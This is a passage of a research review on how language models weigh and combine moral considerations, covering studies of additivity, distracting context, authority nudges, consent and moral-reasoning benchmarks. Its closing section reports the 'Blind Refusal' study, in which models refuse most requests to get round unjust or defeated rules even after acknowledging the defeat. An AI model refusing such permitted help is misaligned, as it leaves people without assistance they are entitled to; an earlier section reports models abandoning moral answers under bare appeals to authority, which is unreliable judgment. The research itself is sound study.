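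The sum of the ratings for each act alone explained 73% of the variance in the ratings of people who had done both acts. Across models, the figure ranged from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash.

However, the models did not add exactly. A person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong had almost the same summed rating as a person with two minor virtues (2,119 against 2,120, averaged over the models). But the person with the extreme virtue was rated 35 points higher on average, and higher in every model. This advantage for extreme acts is consistent but small, since a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons by the Elo formula.

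Understated ratings for the extreme acts don't appear to explain the premium. An act that wins every comparison might deserve a higher single-act rating than it gets, but the premium rose to 43 points when the researchers left out acts that had won or lost every comparison. It also remained when they allowed for a curved relation between the summed ratings and the final ratings.

People do not simply add up deeds either. Zhang and colleagues summarise two classic experiments. In 1972, Michael Birnbaum found that when people judged someone for two wrongs, they did more than average them. Their verdict also depended on how much the two wrongs differed in severity, and it leaned towards the worse one. In 1974, Dwight Riskey and Birnbaum mixed good and bad deeds and found that the worst deed dominated the verdict and good deeds only partly made up for it.

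Like these participants, the models give extra weight to extreme acts, but this was clearest for an extreme virtue rather than an extreme wrong. The models rated two minor wrongs above an extreme wrong with a minor virtue, as we would expect from Riskey and Birnbaum's finding. But the summed ratings were less closely matched in that comparison, so it is weaker evidence that the models depart from adding.

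Zhang and colleagues also asked 25 people to make ten of the comparisons. When one person's summed rating was much higher, the participants agreed with the models 91% of the time. When the sums were nearly equal and one person had an extreme virtue, they agreed with the models only 62% of the time, and the margin of error included 50%. All ten models, by contrast, favoured the same person in every one of these near-equal comparisons.

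The experiment cannot distinguish adding from averaging, as the researchers acknowledge. Each person in it has two acts, so the sum is always twice the average and gives the same ranking. The two rules differ when people have different numbers of acts. If a woman who once saved a child from a fire also holds a door open for someone, an adder thinks slightly better of her, while an averager thinks slightly worse of her because the small kindness lowers her average.

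A figure of 73% is also weaker support for adding than it sounds. In the earlier example, a woman may have promised a man money, and he may have threatened her. Suppose a judge handles these cases perfectly, giving her reason to pay a strength of 1 if she promised freely and 0 otherwise. The table compares this judge with the closest additive judge, who starts from 0.25, adds 0.5 for a promise and subtracts 0.5 for a threat.

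| Case | Perfect judge | Closest additive judge |
|---|---|---|
| Promise, no threat | 1 | 0.75 |
| Promise, threat | 0 | 0.25 |
| No promise, no threat | 0 | 0.25 |
| No promise, threat | 0 | −0.25 |

The additive judge explains two-thirds of the variance in the perfect judge's answers, even though the perfect judge never adds anything. It also gives some force to the extorted promise, which is the mistake a tester would most want to catch. Birnbaum had already warned that a good overall fit is weak evidence of how someone combines deeds, because any rule in which every deed counts will fit well.

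A more basic limit is that the acts in each profile are separate deeds, so neither is an enabler or a disabler for the other. If someone rescues a baby and on another occasion lies to a friend to avoid a trip to the airport, the lie does not stop the rescue from counting. Even a model that handled coerced promises perfectly might therefore add up the acts' moral weights in this experiment, and it would be correct to do so.

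Testing whether a model lets one fact cancel another would require a second fact about the same act as the first. For example, a man might pull a child from a burning house but have set the fire himself so that he could look like a hero. An additive judge would condemn the arson but still give him full credit for the rescue, while most people would probably give him little or none.

### Adding context to a dilemma

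Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied details within a single case in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They started with difficult dilemmas from an earlier dataset, MoralChoice. In each dilemma, one of the two available actions breaks a moral rule such as "Do not kill". In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

The researchers added three kinds of context. The first stated a benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life. The second described suffering vividly, with phrases such as "terrified screams". The third gave the decision-maker a personal relationship with the people at risk, for example by changing the hostages to "your family". GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and the researchers reviewed them. The dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 dilemmas, with 269 versions about consequences,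 138 about suffering and 178 about relationships.

Twenty-two models answered each question about the dilemmas 60 times, with variations in the question's format and the order of the answers. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the models leaned towards keeping the rule. Added context made nearly all of them more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, consequences had the largest effect, followed by suffering and then relationships. Some models differed, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which responded most to suffering and relationships.

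Strict models shifted about as much as lenient ones, which is weak evidence that each kind of context has a fixed weight. The comparison uses each model's average, which may hide large differences between dilemmas. A model that adds up fixed weights also would not produce equal changes in probability, because the same small weight can shift a probability near 50% by many percentage points but barely change one near 0% or 100%.

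Context shifts people's judgments too. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, relationships raised the preference for breaking the rule by 12 points, suffering by about 11 and consequences by about 8, the reverse of the models' average order. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas also poorly predicted whether context would affect it the way it affected people. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with the survey on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts in response to suffering correlated with people's at 0.61. These correlations are rough because they rest on only 20 dilemmas.

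A shift towards breaking the rule isn't necessarily a mistake, because each kind of context can be relevant. A greater loss of life is a reason to act, and mentioning it explicitly may add information that the original dilemma left open. Screams may indicate worse suffering. A family tie may intensify the reason to save someone, as holists say of the father and Christy.

A tester could tell an intensifier from an extra weight only by also changing what is at stake, as with Christy's grazed knee. For example, the gang might plan only to lock the hostages in a room for an hour, and the tester would check whether the relationship then had a smaller effect. Sauter and Schirmer changed one factor at a time, and they note that their design cannot show how factors interact. Kagan's warning about inferring a factor's weight from one pair of cases also applies here.

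The researchers also tried to control the shifts from inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As a model reads a text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations. For each dilemma, they subtracted the activations for the original version from those for the version with added context. They then averaged the differences for each kind of context, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the context had moved the model further towards breaking the rule. Each average is called a steering vector.

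They added a multiple of the vector to the activations at a middle or later layer while the model judged 32 held-out dilemmas. Positive multiples strengthened the model's response to the context, while negative multiples weakened it and, when large enough, reversed it. Steering lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

The result shows that adding a constant vector inside the network is enough to change the verdicts. It doesn't establish that the model itself has a weight for "family" that it adds to a total, because the intervention was additive by design. The researchers averaged over many dilemmas and then added the same vector to each one. The model may not produce the same change itself when it reads about a family in danger, and if it does, the change may depend on how great the danger is. The researchers also steered only one fairly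 small model.

### Details that should not count

A foul smell is neither a reason to leave an injured stranger by the road nor a condition on any other reason. If it changes a model's verdict, the model must be responding to something other than the smell's role in the case, and its unpleasantness is an obvious candidate. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* Psychologists had earlier reported similar effects in people, for example that shoppers were more helpful when the air smelled pleasant.

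The researchers chose 30 short stories and 30 images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. In one pleasant story someone goes on a picnic, and in an unpleasant one someone notices a bad smell. They left out stories about events such as a death in the family, which might excuse a person from ordinary duties. They placed the stories at the start of questions from three collections of moral cases, including MoralChoice, and gave the combined text to GPT-4.1 and three small models.

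In the MoralChoice dilemmas with no clear answer, the stories changed the probability of choosing a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In cases with a clear answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B about 30 points less likely to choose the right action.

Less than half of that drop seems to come from the story's unpleasantness. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the right action by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did in any of the models. So for Llama, at least 20 of the 30 points came from putting any story before the question. This is still a failure, but it seems to result more from the extra text than from the model adding up morally loaded details.

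The results from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday situations, fit the additive view better. In these tests, the models judged other people's behaviour. The small model Gemma-3-4B was 53 points more likely to call the behaviour wrong after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. Both conditions included an extra story, so the difference must come from the stories' content. In longer posts about personal conflicts, the stories still changed verdicts, but not in a consistent direction.

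Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to that context. Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering made little difference. In one case, its reasoning suggested that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate might have put the person in a bad mood. The model was predicting what someone in that mood would do, although the question was what they should do.

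Shaw and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger models, and the effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1 than for the other models tested. The small models had 3 or 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than the models behind the leading chatbots. The study is therefore good evidence that some small models respond to moral charge, but much weaker evidence about the models most people use.

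van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested larger models on 2,939 posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model rewrote each post in 11 ways while keeping the conflict the same. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

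Overall, 12.4% of verdicts changed after rewriting. Of those changes, 58% (about 7% of all verdicts on rewritten posts) reversed whether the narrator was culpable. The rest left that unchanged, for example by moving from "the other party" to "no one". Reversals made up 28% of GPT-4.1's changes, compared with 78% of Qwen's.

Small changes to a post, such as a different location or an extra irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Verdicts changed about as often when the models judged the same post repeatedly, so these details probably had little or no effect. Retelling the conflict in a different voice, without the forum's vocabulary, changed 24.3% of verdicts. Third-person versions changed more verdicts than first-person ones, although neither was meant to add any facts about what had happened.

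The most useful changes for testing the additive view are those meant to shift the blame, which altered 10.8% of verdicts. For instance, the narrator might add that everyone they had talked to said the narrator was wrong. This moved verdicts towards blaming the narrator, but it may be some evidence that the narrator was at fault, since the people they talked to may know those involved. A remark that the other party had "done this kind of thing before" is even more plainly relevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that changing the verdict in such cases may be a reasonable response to new information.

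Claims of innocence backfired, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points across all the posts. In one post, the narrator had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed no one, but all three blamed him when the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of his question.

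A judge who added up how favourable each sentence sounds would have become more lenient. An additive judge could still produce the result if it had learned that people who protest their innocence are often in the wrong, and so gave such claims a negative weight. But that weight would reflect what the claim suggests about the narrator, so models could not be responding only to the surface tone of a story.

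The form of the question mattered more than most changes to the story. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. A 10-point shift after a change to the story is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also vary the form of the question, as Sauter and Schirmer did.

A third study of irrelevant influence used other people's opinions. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on factual and moral questions with two possible answers. Some prompts began with a nudge, a note that leading experts or a large majority favoured one answer. The note gave no argument, and it could favour either the answer that the original datasets labelled correct or the one they labelled incorrect.

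The researchers measured how often a nudge corrected a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one, then divided the first rate by the second. A ratio above 1 means a model follows good nudges more readily than bad ones. The average ratio was 1.58 for factual questions but only 1.04 for moral ones, where strong nudges changed about 37% of answers in either direction. Kim and Flanigan call this directional blindness.

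Asking the models to reason first made them follow more nudges, both good and bad, on moral questions. Telling them to judge independently made them follow fewer of both. Neither instruction made them noticeably better at telling the two apart.

A problem with the labels weakens these results as evidence that models lack any stable moral judgment. Without any nudge, the models agreed with the labels on 50.3% of the moral questions, which is about chance. Even GPT-4o scored 48.6%. If the labels have no connection with a model's own judgments, then its "right" and "wrong" answers are two random groups. The model will abandon answers in both groups about equally often, so the ratio will be close to 1 however good its judgment is.

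Kim and Flanigan tried to rule out unclear questions by looking only at those on which at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer. The ratio was still close to 1. But judging from the counts they report, the models matched the label only about 51% of the time on these questions too. Models that agree with one another but not with the labels may share a view that the labels don't capture, or they may all favour the same answer letter when unsure. The ratio doesn't show in either case that the models can't tell a good moral correction from a bad one.

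The study shows that a bare appeal to authority or popularity can change many moral answers. When a strong nudge opposed moral answers that matched the label, GPT-4o changed about 13% of them, and 34% when it had to give a sentence or two of reasoning first. This is a weakness, but expert opinion is not one of the morally loaded details of a case. A judge who defers too readily to experts might still understand how threats affect promises.

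### Noticing a detail and weighing it

The philosopher Seth Lazar and his research group view models more favourably than the distractor studies suggest. They treat moral judgment as several skills, beginning with identifying which features of a case are morally relevant. A model could identify these features well but weigh them badly, so evidence about one skill isn't enough to judge the other.

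In *Discerning What Matters*, the same group (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) first compared six models with ordinary people on 12 published cases. Raters judged the models to be at least as good as people at every skill, including noticing the relevant features. The group then wrote 12 new cases that buried those features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at picking them out.

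*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, reached the opposite conclusion. It tested eight models on 1,000 cases. The models listed the morally relevant features of each case twice, once from the original text and once with noise added. The noise included irrelevant details, unrelated chat histories and the emotional stories that Shaw and colleagues had used. A program then measured how similar in meaning the two lists were.

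The noise often changed how many features the models listed, but the lists stayed similar in meaning under every kind of noise. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, writes that the models "see right through the noise". He acknowledges that the test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones, although a weak model with half a billion parameters failed it badly.

The method measures only whether a list stays the same, so a model that overlooked the same threat in both versions would pass. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on clean cases. This is reasonable for the obvious features of a short story but less so for subtle ones.

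The two studies that used the same emotional stories suggest that a story can change how a model weighs features without changing which ones it identifies, since the stories altered verdicts in one study and left the lists of features largely intact in the other. But the studies used different models and different cases, and the larger verdict shifts came from small models, which might have produced unstable lists as well. A direct test would be to ask the same model for a list and a verdict on the same case, with and without the irrelevant story. If the verdict changed but the list stayed the same, the fault would lie in how the model used the features it had listed.

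The 2025 study includes separate scores for noticing and weighing. On the published cases, raters preferred GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to people on both skills, but preferred DeepSeek V3 only for noticing. This is evidence that the skills differ, but it is slight because raters comparing two written answers may respond to their length or style, as Lazar himself points out.

That study's measure of weight also cannot represent enablers and disablers. Kilov and colleagues asked the models to divide 100 points among the features they had listed. Suppose a model is asked whether a woman should pay the man who extorted her promise, and it lists "she promised" and "he threatened her". Giving the promise any points suggests that it still counts. Giving all 100 to the threat seems to treat the threat as a reason not to pay, when it only removes her reason to pay.

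Even complete and stable lists of features have the same gap. A model might list both the promise and the threat every time, regardless of which irrelevant story came first, and still conclude that she owes him part of the money.

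## The view that models use moral considerations much as competent people do

Models learn from advice columns, court judgments and family arguments in which people explain why a forced promise isn't binding, or why a surgeon needs the patient's consent however much good the operation would do. To predict such text well, a model may have to learn how facts bear on one another, as well as whether each one sounds good or bad. Optimists therefore think that current models already handle consent, coercion and fault roughly as a competent person does, and that low scores mostly come from poor tests.

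An early study gave this view only partial support. In *MoCa*, Nie and colleagues (2023) took stories from 24 cognitive science papers and compared models' causal and moral judgments with those of the original participants. Newer models agreed with people more often overall but weighted the individual factors quite differently. Researchers have since tested duress and intention, but the most interesting evidence for this view is about consent.

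### Which lies defeat consent

On the standard philosophical account, consent makes an act permissible only if the person gives it freely, competently and knowingly, so coercion, incapacity and fraud each invalidate it. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers found that most people accept only part of this account. American survey respondents largely agreed that coercion and incapacity invalidate consent. But in more than two dozen scenarios, including surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts, large majorities thought that someone who had been tricked into agreeing had still given valid consent.

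One of Sommers's studies compared two kinds of lie. A customer wants to buy something to earn reward points for a trip. He hardly cares what he buys, because he plans to give it to charity. In one version, the clerk tells him the product is a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk describes the product truthfully but falsely says that the purchase will earn points. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the customer had consented and how much the lie mattered to him.

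Participants thought the lie about the points mattered more, yet they also saw more consent after it. If they had judged consent only by how much the lie mattered, they would have given the opposite answer. They seem to have cared about what the customer had agreed to. He never agreed to buy a camera, whereas in the version with the lie about the points he did agree to buy the product, though for a false reason. The common law draws a similar line between "fraud in the factum", a lie about the nature of the act itself, and "fraud in the inducement", a lie about something more tangential.

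Calling a lie "essential" merely because people think it defeats consent would be circular, so Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looked for a separate measure in how people describe actions. The "by" test, based on whether it sounds right to say that someone did one thing by doing another, predicted judgments of consent, but a test of what the person was "basically doing" did not.

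In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated the study of the two lies with eight models from eight companies, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Each model played 202 invented people with different ages, incomes and political views. No session included both versions of the story, so a model could not adjust one answer to contrast with the other. The average ratings were as follows.

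| | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much it mattered: people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much it mattered: models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| Consent: people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Consent: models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Seven of the eight models rated consent higher after the lie about the points, and seven rated that lie as mattering more, but only six showed both halves of the human pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the lie about the points as mattering much more but rated consent slightly lower after it. When the models answered without playing invented people, seven showed both halves.

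This is evidence against the crudest additive view, on which a model finds less consent the worse a lie is for the victim. The models' answers depended to some extent on what the lie was about, as people's did. But the result doesn't show that the models treat any fact as an enabler of consent, because a judge who lowers a consent score by three for a lie about the product and by two for a lie about the points would produce the same order.

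The models' average ratings also stayed near the bottom of the scale in both versions, while people's average was above the midpoint of 4 for one lie and below it for the other. The models' ratings therefore mostly fit the philosophical account, on which fraud defeats consent, and only faintly reflected the ordinary view. Arbel speculates that later training, meant to make models safe, made them less likely to find consent.

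Arbel also asked only whether the customer had consented, not whether the shop could rightly keep his money. If consent is a condition, its presence should change what others may do. Sommers investigated this in other studies, which compared deceived agreement with no agreement and with coerced agreement, but Arbel did not repeat those. His replication therefore provides some evidence about what models require for consent, but much less about how consent affects their judgments of what others may do.

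The models may also have been trained on the original study, since Sommers's article is freely available online and prints its scenarios in an appendix. Keeping the two versions in separate sessions prevents a model from comparing them, but the published result could still influence its answers. If the models had reproduced Sommers's averages, we would expect much higher consent ratings than 2.08 and 2.42. They could still have learned from the article which lie people thought left more consent.

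Legal writing is another possible source. Arbel presents the pattern as contrary to legal doctrine, but it closely resembles the common-law distinction between the two kinds of fraud, which many law textbooks explain. A model that learned this distinction from a textbook understands something about what consent requires if it can apply the distinction to unfamiliar cases, but not if it only recognises the story about the bicycle. Researchers could check this by writing new stories and using the "by" test to predict which lies should defeat consent.

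Arbel's other two replications also support the optimists up to a point. In the original study behind one of them, people judged someone's failure to take a precaution as much more negligent when 90% of people took it than when 10% did, a difference of 4.98 points on a 21-point scale. Whether the precaution was cheap enough to be worth taking made a difference of only 1.11 points, which could have been due to chance. Models were also influenced more by how common the precaution was, but both effects were far larger, at 9.71 and 4.41 points.

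In the third replication, a company promises a consumer that there will be no fee, and he then finds a $2.99 fee in the fine print. All eight models, like the people in the original study, rated a court as fairly likely to enforce the fee, gave lower ratings for whether the consumer had consented to it, and gave the lowest ratings for its fairness. A model that responded only to how bad the story sounds would have given three similar ratings.

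### Marking models against experts' lists

The broader case for optimism comes from tests that cover many topics besides consent. The largest, *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, some about advising a person and others about an AI system acting by itself. Experts in moral philosophy, 53 in all, wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning about these dilemmas should include or avoid. In one dilemma, a student wants to bring a German shepherd to college, and one criterion is whether the answer honestly assesses if a small dormitory room suits a large, active dog.

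Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another language model marks each criterion as met or unmet by the answer. An answer scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

Chiu and colleagues first marked the reasoning that 14 models produced before giving their final answers. On average, this reasoning satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations. The lowest figure, 48%, was for criteria about integrating considerations and justifying trade-offs between them. The gap between 48% and 53% is small, so it is only weak evidence that models are worst at the part of moral reasoning that involves the roles of facts. Also, one of the failures that Chiu and colleagues describe, missing the causal link between relying on an AI chess tutor and playing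 worse in tournaments, has little to do with telling a reason from a background condition.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test treats models unfairly because the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote advice, and good advice leaves out many points that belong on a complete checklist. So they asked models to write checklists too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and measured how much of the philosophers' checklists the models' checklists covered.

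| Model | Its open answer | Its checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |

Length alone doesn't seem to explain why the models' checklists captured more. GPT-5.4's had about 36 items per case in a sample of 100, but Gemini's averaged about 23, the same as the philosophers'. A more serious problem is that the marking changed along with the task. For the checklists, the judging model looked for the underlying moral point of each criterion, which is easier to satisfy than the full wording it applied to the open answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more generous marking.

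The models' checklists also contained points that the philosophers' lists lacked. Even in the 100 cases where the philosophers had the most points of their own, the models had 2.26 times as many. But about 45% of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly or suggesting concrete steps. The two groups had about the same number of extra points on harms and benefits.

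Zhu and Lazar then argue that many of the philosophers' criteria are too specific. Under the benchmark's instructions, criteria should cover points that most good answers would include, but GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria in the 500 public cases failed this requirement. One such criterion required an answer to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made these criteria more general, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The higher score is hard to interpret, because broader criteria are usually easier to meet, whether or not the original ones were unfair.

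Another result supports the optimists better. To check the benchmark, Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. These pieces scored only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1 on the benchmark's formula. Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so this is not a fair comparison with models. But it suggests that a score of 70% is compatible with good moral reasoning.

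Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, found that a test's format can also hide models' competence. They took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, gave models either the premises or the conclusion, and asked them to supply the other. They scored the answers by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the right statements and adds few wrong ones.

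Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Many lost marks by offering several conclusions when only one was correct. A model that gives the right conclusion along with three wrong ones gets an F1 of 0.4. Five models then received clearer instructions that explained the marking and stated how many premises to expect, and their average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Each of the five scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with its best format, but this overstates the improvement because the researchers chose the formats after seeing the results.

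The smaller rise, to 0.58, is better evidence that the original format lowered the models' scores. That is still well short of a perfect score, and nobody has tested how well philosophers would do. Removing the source passage made little difference and sometimes helped, which suggests that the models had already learned many of these well-known arguments. A model can memorize that an argument has three premises without being able to build a similar argument about an unfamiliar case.

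### Picking out what matters in a case

Kilov and colleagues' comparison of models with ordinary people is also more favourable to models than its main result suggests. Three of the six models were worse than people at noticing relevant features among irrelevant details, but in those same cases no model was significantly worse at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a clear conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest gap in noticing features, and even that gap corresponds to winning about 41% of comparisons with a human answer. The researchers also used the best of several human answers to each case, but only the first answer from each model.

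Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any of these skills. Perhaps their training doesn't help with everyday conflicts. Or perhaps the raters, who were members of the public, missed finer distinctions. In that case, they might also have missed a model's mistake about whether a fact was a reason or a condition.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge, using fixed legal materials rather than raters' preferences. They gave it an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. The defendant had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the main legal question was whether he could be guilty of aiding those crimes without specifically directing his help towards them. Under the precedent provided, specific direction was necessary for guilt in half the runs and unnecessary in the other half. The researchers also varied whether the defendant regretted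 the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal.

The precedent works much like an enabler, because a lack of proof that the defendant directed his help towards the crimes is a reason to overturn the conviction only if guilt requires specific direction. His later remorse has no bearing on this legal question, although it may well affect how people feel about him.

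When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in 49 of 50 runs. When the precedent went against the conviction, GPT-4o still upheld it about three-quarters of the time, so it followed the law only in part. The defendant's likeability had no significant effect. In an earlier experiment with the same case, 31 US federal judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. Law students, like GPT-4o, followed the precedent and disregarded sympathy.

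Newer models were less consistent. Posner and Saran gave four of them the complete documents and tested each at two randomness settings. The models were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant in three of the eight tests and harsher towards him in one. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues about sympathy because it read summaries of the longest documents. But they also report that those cues were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

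Posner and Saran doubt that disregarding sympathy makes GPT-4o a better judge. Law students also disregarded it, and few people would prefer them to experienced judges, who may depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad result. GPT-4o's result is still encouraging evidence that a model can set aside a morally loaded detail that has no legal role. But it doesn't establish that the model used the precedent as a condition, because the evidence about specific direction was the same in every run. A further version could include proof that the defendant did direct his help towards the crimes. The precedent should then make no difference to the verdict, though it would still influence a judge who gave it a fixed weight.

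### Listing a consideration and giving it a role

The main objection to the optimists is that a model can list every relevant consideration without distinguishing their roles. In Dancy's argument about the promise, for example, only one of the four premises is a reason. A model that recovered all four would get full marks on an argument-reconstruction test, and a checklist that mentioned all four would match a philosopher's list well. Neither result would show whether the model could identify which premise is the reason, or recognize that a threat would cancel it.

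One of the rewritten criteria from Zhu and Lazar's study shows how a checklist can lose this information. A person has alarming symptoms that may come from contaminated drugs or from a panic attack. The original criterion required an answer to say that calming techniques will be more helpful *if* the cause is panic rather than the drugs. This makes the cause a condition on whether there is good reason to use the techniques. The new version requires an answer to recognise uncertainty about the cause and weigh the limited role of calming techniques against a possible emergency. That may be better medical advice, but an answer can now meet the criterion by weighing the two considerations without stating the condition that connects them.

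The results for small models strengthen the objection. In Zhu and Lazar's study, Llama 3.2 3B wrote checklists that captured 81.2% of the philosophers' points, only slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet irrelevant stories greatly changed this model's verdicts, even in clear cases. Zhu and Lazar take the small models' success as a sign that moral knowledge is widespread among models, but it is equally a sign that writing a good checklist requires little of the skill needed to reach a sound verdict.

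In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026), Haas and colleagues raise a more general version of this worry. They distinguish moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. For example, a model might approve of a kidney transplant and cite the donor's consent, when it would have approved without that consent because a life was at stake. Its explanation would resemble a competent person's, but the donor's consent would have played no part in the verdict.

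Optimists can reply that people's explanations have the same weakness. The federal judges in the war-crimes experiment were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, but none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. If a model is disqualified for giving a convincing explanation that leaves out what influenced its verdict, those judges should be disqualified too. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons. They argue that critics have overstated the evidence that models reason badly, and the effects of format and marking support this.

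This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof of inner understanding before crediting a model with any moral skill. It is a weaker reply to the worry about roles, because mistaking a consideration's role leads to wrong verdicts. Suppose a model approves of the transplant when the donor agrees and rejects it when he refuses, however many lives his organs would save. If it does the same in unfamiliar cases, it treats consent as a condition in the way that matters to the donor, even if it learned to do so by imitation. But a model that lists all the right considerations, with consent first, still fails to protect him if it approves the transplant despite his refusal once enough lives are at stake. It also fails to protect him if it identifies his refusal as decisive and then recommends the operation anyway.

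## The view that models recognise defeaters but do not act on them

Some researchers think current models often recognise the fact that should settle a moral question but do not act on it. For example, a model might call a donor's refusal decisive and then recommend the operation anyway. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. He is much more confident that models have analytical competence than that they have practical competence.

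*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models can judge when people should break a moral rule. More recent studies also look at what a model does after making such a judgment.

### Requests to get round bad rules

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models would help someone break a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. In each of its 1,290 short requests, a person describes a rule and asks for help doing what it forbids. The rule is fair and properly applied in 209 control cases, and something defeats it in the other 1,081. The table gives an example of each type and the average share of answers that helped.

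| Type of case | Illustration | Helped |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate authority | A military junta imposes a curfew | 33% |
| Defective content | An employer bans red clothing for no reason | 24% |
| Unfair application | A city fines one street vendor and ignores dozens of others | 24% |
| Justified exception | A parent speeds to hospital with a child who is having an allergic reaction | 23% |
| Control | A speed limit protects children near a school | 4% |

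Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the requests. Automated checks kept only cases in which a politically moderate person would agree at once that the rule was unjust, misapplied or illegitimate, or that the exception was warranted. The researchers then sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. GPT-5.4 scored each answer without being told which model had written it. It recorded whether the answer gave usable help, whether it engaged with the fact that defeated the rule, and whether it mentioned some harm separate from the rule-breaking.

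Models helped with 24.6% of the requests about defeated rules and 4.2% of the controls. Yet they engaged with the defeating fact in 57.5% of their answers about defeated rules, compared with 4.5% for controls. They did so in 56.5% of the refusals. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models can reason about whether a rule deserves obedience but do not act on this reasoning.

Their figures imply that models helped in about 26% of the answers that engaged with the defeating fact and in about 23% of those that didn't. Discussing what was wrong with the rule therefore made almost no difference overall to whether the person got help.

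The overall figure hides large differences between developers. The next table gives the results for one model from each family.

| Model | Engaged, defeated rules | Helped, defeated rules | Helped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 30% | 58% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 39% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 33% | 3% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 82% | 32% | 4% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 26% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 65% | 15% | 0% |
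| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 67% | 10% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 fits the view best. It discussed the defeating fact in two-thirds of its answers but helped in only a tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-3 Super also discussed it far more often than they helped. Grok-4 helped most, but it also helped a third of the people who wanted to evade good rules, so it was mainly more permissive.

Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't fit the pattern. It distinguished defeated rules from good ones better than most models, but wrote about the defeating fact much less often than Claude or GPT-5.4. It helped about half the time when it engaged with that fact, and about three times in ten when it didn't. A model may well notice that a rule is absurd and help without commenting on the rule, and the scoring would count that answer as not engaging. So engagement measures what a model writes about the defeater, which may be more or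 less than it recognises.

### Cancelled rules and outweighed rules

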